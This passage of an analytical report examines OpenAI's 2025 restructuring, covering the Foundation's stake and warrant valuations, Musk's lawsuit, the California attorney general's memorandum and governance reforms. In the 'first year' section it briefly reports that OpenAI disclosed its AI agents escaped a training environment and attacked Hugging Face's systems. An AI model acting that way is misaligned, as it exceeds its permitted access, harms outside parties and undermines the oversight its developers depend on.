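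OpenAI also wrote that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company at closing, so this will be true only if the warrant pays out or Microsoft's share shrinks faster than the Foundation's.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The warrant's timing weakens this concern, because by OpenAI's description the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, not on how soon the price rises tenfold. A boom that peaked in 2030 and faded by 2040 would bring the Foundation nothing from the warrant. The warrant therefore gives the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI to become very valuable, but not much reason to hurry.

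### The 2025 tax filing

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI's shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The figures come from the first tax filing since the deal, which The New York Times obtained. The total of $167 billion makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The nonprofit had reported gross receipts of $691,271 in OpenAI's tax filing for the previous year.

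If the Foundation still owned 26 percent at the end of the year, the $140.2 billion implies that the company was worth about $539 billion, 8 percent more than in October. The rights to shares are very probably the warrant, because it is the only such right that OpenAI describes and ifeng.com (凤凰网) refers to the Foundation's holdings as shares and warrants.

News reports of the filing do not explain how anyone arrived at $26.8 billion, but OpenAI's leaked accounts may contain a clue. Quartz (2026) reports that the company recorded a loss of $41.55 billion in 2025 from changes in the fair value of its "convertible interests and warrant liability". A loss of this kind for the company is a gain for whoever holds the claims. OpenAI's accountants must have valued some warrant that year, but Quartz does not say who held it. Most of the loss may have come from the convertible interests, which belonged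 to investors who had put in money before the restructuring.

The $26.8 billion gives a rough idea of the warrant's size. Suppose the set price is ten times the share price, safe debt pays 4 percent, and the Black-Scholes option formula applies. If OpenAI's yearly volatility is 40 percent, a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover shares equal to about 24 percent of the company. At 80 percent volatility, it would cover about 7 percent.

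If the share price had risen twentyfold by 2040, the Foundation could buy the shares for half their value. Its gain would equal about 12 percent of the company in the first case and 3 percent in the second. Both might count as "significant", but if the company were worth $10 trillion, the larger gain would be worth roughly $900 billion more to the charity.

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. It would probably have to disclose the warrant's terms to buyers then, since the warrant could reduce the value of their shares.

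### What the stake is worth now

OpenAI's last reported valuation was $852 billion in June 2026, according to Garfinkle. If the Foundation still owned 26 percent, its shares would be worth about $222 billion. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September, or about 23 percent of that valuation. OpenAI has probably sold new shares since the deal, reducing the Foundation's percentage as the company became more valuable.

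On these figures, the Foundation's original shares have gained about 54 percent, from $130 billion to $200 billion. For the warrant to pay out, the share price would have to rise to 6.5 times its current level by October 2040, or by about 14 percent a year.

The June valuation may already be out of date. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. The Foundation holds almost all of its wealth in OpenAI, so a fall in the share price would affect it far more than it would a charity with varied investments.

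### How the price compares with earlier offers

The dollar amounts rose throughout the negotiations, but so did the value of the company. The percentages are more useful for comparing the offers.

| Date | What the nonprofit was offered or held | Amount | Value of the company | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reported plan for its shares | $30 billion | $157 billion to $340 billion | 9% to 19% |
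| February 2025 | Musk group's bid for all its assets | $97.4 billion | $300 billion to $340 billion | 29% to 32% |
| October 2025 | Shares received | $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% |
| December 2025 | Shares and rights to shares | $167 billion | About $539 billion | 31% |

The shares the Foundation received in October were worth a third more than the total Musk's group had offered. As a fraction of the company's value at the time, though, the bid was slightly higher than those shares alone and about equal to the shares and the warrant together.

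This comparison favors the deal. Musk's group would have taken control of OpenAI, whereas the nonprofit received about the same percentage and kept the right to appoint the directors. The bidders also never showed that they had the money. But if their offer was too low a price for a claim on most of OpenAI's possible profits, the October price isn't fair just because it matches that offer.

### Comparing the shares with the old claim

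The profit caps allow an estimate of the minimum value of what the nonprofit gave up. Under the terms Fortune reported in 2023, everyone except the nonprofit could collect at most about $259 billion in total. Because that money would be collected over many years, the right to it can't be worth more than $259 billion today. So if the company was worth $500 billion and the caps were fixed, the nonprofit's claim was worth at least $241 billion, or 48 percent of the company.

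The investors' gains support the same conclusion. Under the 2023 cap, Microsoft could have collected at most about $105 billion over the life of its investment, including the $13 billion it put in. In October 2025 it received shares worth $135 billion, with no cap on how much they can rise.

The blogger thezvi made a similar argument after OpenAI announced the deal, writing that the nonprofit had held "the bulk of the profit interests" in the company. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. Transformer describes the warrant as OpenAI's answer to such criticism. But the warrant begins to pay only when the share price has risen tenfold, whereas a fixed cap of $259 billion was already well below the company's value.

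The calculation depends on the assumption that the caps were fixed, but Microsoft's cap was to rise by 20 percent a year. If every cap rose at that rate for ten years, investors could collect about $1.5 trillion before the nonprofit received all the remaining profits. The table below shows the nonprofit's old claim as a percentage of the company. It applies the option formula to a company worth $500 billion, with a single payout in ten years and an interest rate of 4 percent.

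| Yearly volatility | Caps fixed at their 2023 level | All caps rising 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 6% |
| 40% | 73% | 29% |
| 80% | 88% | 71% |

The shares and the warrant together were worth about 31 percent of the company. If the caps were fixed, the nonprofit received less than half of what it gave up at every level of volatility. If the caps were all rising, it did very well at 20 percent volatility, about broke even at 40 percent, and received less than half of what it gave up at 80 percent.

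OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled in the year before the deal. Some of the increase was new investors' money, but a company whose value can grow that fast is more likely to belong in the bottom row than in the top one. The trial evidence shows a rising cap only for Microsoft. If everyone else's cap had stayed at its 2023 level, the old claim would have been worth about 48 percent of the company even at 40 percent volatility.

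The nonprofit gave up much of what it would have gained from extraordinary success in exchange for more money in ordinary outcomes. If the caps had stayed fixed, its 26 percent share of all profits would pay more than the old claim until OpenAI's total lifetime profits reached about $350 billion. If every cap had increased for ten years, that point would be about $2 trillion. At $5 trillion in profits, the old claim would have paid about $3.5 trillion even with those increases, compared with $1.3 trillion for the 26 percent share.

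That trade would be sensible for most charities, but it is harder to justify for OpenAI's nonprofit, whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. If AGI makes OpenAI's owners extremely rich, many other people may have lost their jobs or bargaining power, and the charity's money would be needed most. The nonprofit's old claim would have given it the most money in that case.

### The case that the price was fair

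The estimates so far assume that OpenAI would have been worth $500 billion without the deal. Investors paid that price expecting to get ordinary shares. If the nonprofit had refused the deal, OpenAI would have lost part of SoftBank's money, and those who invested in October 2024 could have demanded their money back with interest.

Suppose the company would have been worth $300 billion without the deal. With all the caps rising and 40 percent volatility, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth about $55 billion. The nonprofit instead received a package worth about $157 billion, if the warrant was worth as much in October as at the end of the year. It would therefore have gained about $100 billion, half of the $200 billion the deal added to the company's value. That would be a good result for a charity whose consent was necessary but whose partners were supplying the money.

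At 80 percent volatility, however, the old claim on the same $300 billion company would have been worth about $194 billion, and the nonprofit would have lost by agreeing to the deal. The argument that it accepted a smaller share of a larger company is therefore sound in principle, but whether the nonprofit gained depends on how much larger the deal made the company and how likely the extraordinary profits were.

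The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint the company's directors, which it might have sold, so it shouldn't be paid as if it had given up all control. But it did give up direct management and its right to govern AGI. *Not For Private Gain* acknowledges that OpenAI would have found it difficult to sell shares to the public while the nonprofit kept that right. If so, investors gained a lot when the nonprofit gave it up, but nothing in the published terms shows that they paid the nonprofit separately for it.

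OpenAI's best remaining argument is that shares give the nonprofit money sooner. Taylor wrote that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", which matters if the mission requires work on safety or public health before then. But the nonprofit could have met that need by selling a small part of its claim, or trading that part for ordinary shares, and keeping the rest. OpenAI's investors wanted the caps removed completely, so they might have rejected such an offer, but there is no public sign that the nonprofit made one.

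### Was the nonprofit underpaid?

On the published evidence, the nonprofit was probably underpaid. The price looks fair if every investor's cap was rising and OpenAI's value was fairly steady, or if refusing the deal would have destroyed a large part of the company. Both are possible, but the first assumes only moderate volatility, which doesn't fit OpenAI's recent history, and the second assumes investors would have abandoned one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

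The size of the shortfall is much less certain. If the old claim was worth 48 percent of the company and the package was worth 31 percent, the nonprofit lost about $85 billion. Other reasonable assumptions give a loss of $200 billion, or none. The terms of the caps come mostly from one press report, and a $50 billion error in the cap for other investors and employees would change all of these results.

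Not For Private Gain proposed the right test, which is to compare the 26 percent stake and the warrant with the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, using the financial projections OpenAI had shown its investors. The coalition thought the package was unlikely to pass. OpenAI could answer by publishing each investor's cap, the terms of the warrant and the advice its board received. A board confident in the price would have good reason to release this information, especially now that the investors have their shares and the nonprofit no longer has a bargaining position to protect.

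Even if the nonprofit was underpaid, it did far better than it would have under the plan reported in January 2025, which would have given it a smaller percentage of the company and no control. It also did better than the health charities that took only cash, because its stake has grown with the company's value since the deal.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

A court dismissed Musk's lawsuit as untimely without ruling on what OpenAI's nonprofit was owed. He claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. Fortune (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

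The law gave Musk three years to sue, so the jury had to decide when that period began. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Musk answered that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment, or that he did not know about it before then. The judge had twice declined to decide the question herself because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

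Musk said that the 2023 investment removed OpenAI's profit caps. That is hard to reconcile with the memo to Microsoft's board, which projected a $92 billion return from an investment that was still capped. The October 2025 deal removed Microsoft's cap, more than a year after Musk filed his lawsuit.

The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. It also did not rule on OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy's argument that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce because his donations came with no conditions. Even if Eddy was right about his donations, the nonprofit's assets would still be bound to the purposes in its founding documents.

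According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit as much as $150 billion if Musk had won. That is more than the nonprofit's shares were worth when the deal closed. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to break up the for-profit. The judge was hearing arguments about remedies when the jury reached its verdict, which ended the hearing. The $150 billion was therefore the most that Musk's side sought, and no court found that the nonprofit had lost that amount.

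Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the verdict, which will make it hard to overturn. If Musk won the appeal, there would probably be more proceedings on his original claims, which concern what OpenAI did before the recapitalization.

No court has ruled on the price the nonprofit accepted in October 2025. The verdict in Musk's case does not apply to the attorneys general, who were not parties to it, so Bonta could still go to court if OpenAI withheld important information from him.

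## Protecting the stake after the deal closes

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took its payment in shares instead of cash, so the public's eventual benefit depends on how the company does, whether the Foundation can turn its shares into money, and how its directors use their power over the company. California's attorney general reached an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 that deals mostly with the directors' power and does little to protect the money.

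### The risks of being paid in shares

The Foundation owns almost nothing except its interest in OpenAI. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI lost half its value, the Foundation would lose about half its assets. The Foundation also plans to fund work on reducing the harm that AI may do, and a serious accident with one of OpenAI's models would make that work more urgent while lowering the price of the shares meant to pay for it.

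An ordinary share gives its owner no right to cash. The company's directors decide whether to pay dividends, and they are unlikely to pay any while the company is losing money. OpenAI's operating losses are nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

A profitable business may still pay its owners nothing, which is partly why Hilton Head Hospital's foundation gave up its 20 percent interest, worth about $6 million at the deal's price, in a joint venture. In all three joint ventures that GAO studied, including Hilton Head's, the nonprofit and the venture had directors in common, but this evidently did not get Hilton Head's foundation paid. That foundation had already received most of the hospital's value in cash, however, whereas OpenAI's received nearly all of its payment in shares.

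The Foundation can sell shares privately, but the market may be too small for what it needs. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that it had secured about $11 billion by early November. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to its first two programs. To raise that much quickly, it would need more than twice what OpenAI had secured, probably from many of the same investors. The Foundation has found some cash, since it paid out hundreds of millions of dollars in grants over eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网.

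California's health foundations had an easier task because WellPoint was already a public company when they received its shares in 1996. They could sell the shares on the stock market and invest the money elsewhere. They missed part of the later rise in price on any shares they sold early, but a charity that must pay grants every year has good reason to want a steadier income.

### How a funding round dilutes the stake

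When OpenAI sells new shares to investors, the Foundation's percentage of the company falls. Investors committed $122 billion in a round completed in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). If the $852 billion valuation reported that June includes the new money, the company was worth $730 billion just before the round, and the new investors received 14.3 percent of the company (122/852). Every earlier owner's percentage therefore fell by about a seventh.

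The table assumes that the Foundation owned 26 percent until then. Its last row adds the round that OpenAI was still trying to complete in December.

| Stage | Value of the company | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the March round | $730 billion | 26% | $190 billion |
| Just after the March round | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| After a $20 billion round at the $1.25 trillion target | $1,250 billion | 21.9% | $274 billion |

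If the March investors paid a fair price, dilution cost the Foundation nothing, because it owned a smaller part of a company with $122 billion more in cash. The Foundation loses money only when the company sells shares for less than they are worth. Suppose OpenAI was worth $1,460 billion before the round, twice what investors assumed. They would have paid $122 billion for shares worth about $226 billion, and the Foundation's part of the loss would have been about $27 billion. Shares given to employees also dilute the Foundation, although the company gets work in return instead of cash.

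New investors could also ask to be paid first. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation allows it to issue about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Owners of preferred shares usually get their money back before common shareholders if a company fails or sells for a low price. OpenAI describes all its equity holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock", so it may not have given anyone such priority in the recapitalization. But it might offer priority later if it has trouble raising money, and the Foundation would then bear more of the loss if OpenAI did badly.

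### Control without owning the shares

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through its Class N shares, which it holds separately from its ordinary equity. It could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) and her coauthor, Orson Aguilar, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

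Selling shares would reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest. At a valuation of $852 billion, a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $19 billion. If it had already sold most of its shares, it could stop a dangerous model without losing as much grant money.

However, the Foundation's ordinary shares help protect the directors it appoints. Not For Private Gain found that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can help remove them. Dismissing a director takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 22.3 percent against a dismissal, the owners of about 86 percent of the other shares would have to support it. If the Foundation had sold all its shares, 67 percent would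 be enough.

The other shareholders still couldn't choose the replacement, so the Foundation could appoint someone with the same views. The greater danger is that directors will avoid unpopular decisions to keep their seats.

The recapitalization also made it harder to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by Schizer, one of Musk's experts, described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him. The Foundation could still replace the company's directors until enough of them agreed to dismiss him, but that would be slower and more public than the vote that removed Altman in November 2023.

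### What a public offering would change

An initial public offering would give the Foundation's shares a daily market price and many more possible buyers. It would also require OpenAI to disclose information it has kept private. Bracy and Aguilar point out that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation does not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has authority. According to Not For Private Gain, an unpublished board document from September 2024 apparently describes the safety committee's powers. Investors have good reason to want to read it, because the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a product.

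Bracy and Aguilar write that OpenAI's nonprofit would be the first 501(c)(3) charity, the main tax-exempt kind, to take a company it controls public. That may be true of this tax category, but WellPoint is a close precedent. Blue Cross of California kept control of WellPoint after the 1993 share sale, and its managers used that control for their own plans until the state intervened. A nonprofit's voting power therefore protects the public only if the people using it are independent of the company.

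EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings, to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full. Bracy and Aguilar want the agency to delay the offering or place conditions on it until OpenAI does so. They worry about SEC proposals that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

Public shareholders may pay less for a company whose products a charity can block, which would lower the value of the Foundation's shares. They may also press the Foundation to give up its Class N shares. The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up.

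OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed a registration statement with the SEC, saying it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out an offering that year. He told Fortune, "We got a lot of stuff to do", and mentioned safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By December 1 OpenAI had moved the expected offering to the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but weak demand in the funding round also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait.

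### What the California memorandum requires

Paragraphs 2 to 6 of the memorandum, published by the California Attorney General, establish who controls the company and for what purpose. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and can also remove them. The company must have the same mission as the Foundation and publish OpenAI's charter as the principles for carrying it out. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and to the public. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

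Paragraph 7 lists what the company cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

- change its governance guidelines;
- change its public-benefit purpose;
- sell itself or its main assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some "Class B" shares;
- change its rules in ways that particularly harm the owner of the Class N shares.

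The company doesn't need the Foundation's approval to sell new shares that carry no vote on directors, so it can keep diluting the Foundation's financial stake without reducing the Foundation's control.

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Paragraphs 9 to 11 put the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The attorney general must receive a copy of the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's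 authority.

In paragraph 12, OpenAI commits to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others. Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation free use of the company's staff, research and models, to the extent that it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the company disagrees about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Paragraph 13 could be one of the most useful terms, because a committee of part-time directors cannot examine a frontier model without engineers.

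Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Paragraph 16 requires conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations, and paragraph 17 requires a public report on the mission at least once a year.

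Under paragraph 21, directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the charity's directors when to put the charity first.

Paragraphs 18 to 20 give the attorney general a continuing role. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a serious weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only once he has all the important facts. He can hire experts to examine any of these changes and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation.

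Twenty-one days is very little time to assess the sale of an AI lab. Maryland took almost 14 months to review CareFirst. The attorney general gets notice but no veto, so he would have to go to court if the Foundation went ahead over his objection. The four changes do not include an ordinary public offering or a sale of the Foundation's own shares. He could learn of either at a regular meeting, but the memorandum gives him no special right to review the price.

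### Who can enforce the terms

The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so members of the public probably cannot enforce it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no penalties, so if OpenAI broke a promise, the attorney general would have to ask a judge to order compliance or rely on his general powers over charities.

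The company is not a party, although many of the terms concern its conduct, so he would have to hold the Foundation responsible for its subsidiary's conduct. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, one of the group's companies, signed for the nonprofit. That signature is legally valid if the lawyer had the authority he claimed, but it gives little confidence that the charity had its own lawyer.

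Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar terms. Her involvement matters mainly because Delaware law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. She can also act if a future California attorney general loses interest. An attorney in her office called the charter "one of the key concessions", according to a Financial Times report quoted by Not For Private Gain.

### The first year

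The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for appointing a second director who serves only the Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It suspects a public relations motive because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Christiano does have the relevant expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director.

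California's paragraph 14, read literally, may require OpenAI to do more than it did. The paragraph refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that someone who was a Foundation director in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Delaware required only that the Foundation's board include two members who do not serve on the company's board.

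Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. They include two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026. OpenAI shared directors to avoid "fragmented governance", according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*. Shared directors know what the company is doing, but to check it they would have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors.

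Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Weissman overlooks Altman's dismissal in 2023, although Altman's return within days supports the broader doubt about the nonprofit's control.

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of self-dealing, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman also owned about $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. His stakes in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, runs Sierra, an AI company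 that partners with OpenAI.

These investments show why directors' independence matters to the charity. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, the Foundation would bear about $220 million of the loss, while a director who owned shares in the supplier would gain. The investments do not prove self-dealing, because a director can disclose an interest and leave the decision to others. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings before the public offering.

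The critics count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years, most recently its Preparedness team, just before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum gives the Foundation the right to demand staff and resources but does not say how many people its safety committee must have. The critics overstate these terms when they write that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that part-time directors could not supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

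OpenAI responded to the attack partly by supporting stricter rules. It wrote to California's governor in favor of independent audits and shutdown controls, and it disclosed several other safety incidents. In November 2026 it announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This improves on relying only on OpenAI's own staff, but it is voluntary, and critics made the same complaint about OpenAI's earlier reforms.

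California's attorney general has evidently kept looking at OpenAI since he agreed not to oppose the deal. In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar reported that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company when it answered their request for public records. They did not say what the investigation covered, but it was probably not the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed only a day before their article appeared. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the office had also announced an investigation of the attack by early September. An investigation does not establish that OpenAI broke the agreement.

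### Other ways to protect the stake

Legal terms may matter less than who applies them. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three settle conflicts in favor of financial interests, despite their different structures. If she is right, the most useful safeguards change who makes the decisions or what those people stand to gain.

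Reducing the overlap between the two boards would do most to make the Foundation's existing powers credible. If four of the nine shared directors left the company's board, six of the Foundation's 11 directors would serve only the charity. They could attend the company's meetings as observers, as Kolter does, to stay informed. The boards would disagree more often, which OpenAI wants to avoid, but a charity that never disagrees with the company it controls is probably not supervising it. GAO warned in 1997 that people who sit on both boards face a potential conflict because the charity has a stake in the company's interests.

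A duty to diversify would protect the grant money. US law generally expects charities to spread their investments unless they have a good reason not to. Federal tax rules also limit how much of one business a private foundation can own, but the limit doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not classed as a private foundation. A fixed selling schedule would be clearer than a general duty. If the Foundation sold 5 percent of its remaining ordinary shares each year, it would raise about $9.5 billion in the first year at the $852 billion valuation, and after ten years it would still have about 60 percent of the ordinary shares it holds now. It would also keep its warrant, so it would still gain if the company were extraordinarily successful. Sales of that size would be much easier after a public offering, and the schedule would then also prevent anyone at the Foundation from timing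 sales using inside information.

Full protection against dilution would be expensive. To keep its 26 percent in the March round, the Foundation would have had to buy about $32 billion of the new shares. If the company had given it those shares for free, the other owners would have lost the same amount and would probably have wanted something in return. A narrower right would make more sense. The directors who serve only the Foundation could be given the right to approve or reject any share sale that is made to insiders, is priced below the last round, or gives the buyers a right to be paid before the Foundation.

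An independent monitor could check, between the attorney general's meetings, whether OpenAI keeps its promises. The outside assessors OpenAI has invited study its models, but a monitor would also examine whether the safety committee gets the staff it asks for and whether directors with outside interests stay out of the relevant decisions. In the hospital conversions, according to GAO, the job of checking that the new owners kept their promises of charity care usually fell to the for-profit hospitals' own boards rather than to an independent monitor.

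California could create such a monitor by expanding paragraph 20, which lets the attorney general hire experts only for changes that require 21 days' notice. The company should pay, since the monitor would be checking its conduct. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the safety committee's important decisions. A monitor could read those records without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

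## What the money should pay for

The OpenAI Foundation's shares are worth roughly $200 billion, and its board decides what they will eventually pay for. The money must serve the Foundation's charitable purpose, which since 2020 has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A skilled lawyer could defend spending on almost any good cause under that wording, so the board's choices matter more than the legal limits on them.

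### How far the purpose limits spending

A charity that has sold its hospital can't carry on as before, so under cy pres it looks for the nearest alternative. OpenAI's nonprofit still exists and still has its purpose, so it should spend the money on that purpose rather than on a substitute.

One way to test a grant is to ask whether it would be just as useful if nobody were trying to build AGI. Research into whether AI models deceive their users would be pointless without advanced AI, and so would help for people who lose their jobs to it. A new hospital ward would be just as useful, so it has little to do with the nonprofit's purpose. Medical research that relies on AI falls in between. An attorney general would struggle to win a case against any of these grants, so the test is better for judging the board's priorities than for enforcing them.

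The coalition that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 argued that assets gathered under the nonprofit's original purpose must still serve that purpose, including its open-source aim. If so, some of the stake should pay for AI tools and data that anyone can use.

### The missing word "safely"

Critics in *OpenAI Report Card* accuse OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. They are right about the tax filings. The nonprofit used to tell the IRS that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, filed under its new name, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

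But a tax return only describes a charity's mission. The certificate of incorporation sets its legal purpose, and in 2020 the nonprofit's certificate committed it to AGI that "benefits all of humanity". The new return therefore brought the description closer to the legal text without changing the Foundation's duties. OpenAI (2025) also left "safely" out of the mission in its May letter to California's attorney general, five months before the deal closed. The terms that do most to protect safety are in the California memorandum.

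The change is still a bad sign. Nobody forced OpenAI to drop the word, and a board that wanted the public to hold it to safe development had good reason to keep that word. The missing phrase about financial return may be more revealing, because the Foundation now depends on that return for nearly all its future grants.

### What the hospitals' money paid for

The 14 hospital conversions that GAO studied left about $931 million for charitable use, including some money the charities already had. Twelve of the hospitals sent their proceeds to foundations, most of which had broad missions in health and wellness. Tulane University kept its proceeds for its endowment, its medical school and working capital. Jacksonville, Alabama, which had owned its hospital, used its proceeds to build a high school and improve city facilities.

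A health mission still allowed a wide range of spending. A Virginia foundation funded a program that gave medicine to people who couldn't afford it, while the Assisi Foundation of Memphis helped pay for an animal hospital. Baptist Community Ministries in Louisiana supported rewards for tips about street crime. An Alabama Baptist association spent some of its hospital money on church development and missions. The Tennessee foundation with the aerospace program probably went furthest from health care.

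Some state regulators wanted the new foundations to stay closer to the hospitals' original missions. Nebraska passed a law that requires hospital proceeds to pay for charitable health care. Connecticut allowed somewhat more, including purposes that matched the intent of the hospital's donors, but it barred anyone affiliated with the hospital from receiving the money.

A rule like Nebraska's would be harder to write for an AI lab. People will still need health care in 50 years, but the most useful safety research of 2026 may be obsolete in five years. A law that listed approved kinds of AI work could soon force the charity to fund things that no longer mattered.

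GAO recorded what the foundations bought and how much they gave in their early years, but not whether anyone's health improved as a result. The table compares those early grants with the money each foundation received.

| Foundation | Money received | Period | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton Head Island | $13 million | Year to June 1996 | $946,000 | 7% |
| Baptist Community Ministries | $112 million | Fall 1997 | $7.8 million | 7% |
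| Assisi | $103 million | Fiscal 1996 | $5.3 million | 5% |
| Annabella R. Jenkins | $25 million | 1996 | $707,000 | 3% |
| John Randolph | $25 million | 1996 | $250,000 | 1% |
| Drs. Bruce and Lee | $90 million | 1996 | $200,000 | 0.2% |
| Mary Black | $62 million | July 1996 to February 1997 | $65,000 | 0.1% |

Three more foundations had not yet made any grants. A slow start is therefore normal for a conversion foundation, and it can be sensible. The Mary Black Foundation, for example, was still waiting for a study of its county's health needs. But a new foundation doesn't have to be slow. Hilton Head's foundation had the least money of the seven and still gave away more in a year than three of the others combined.

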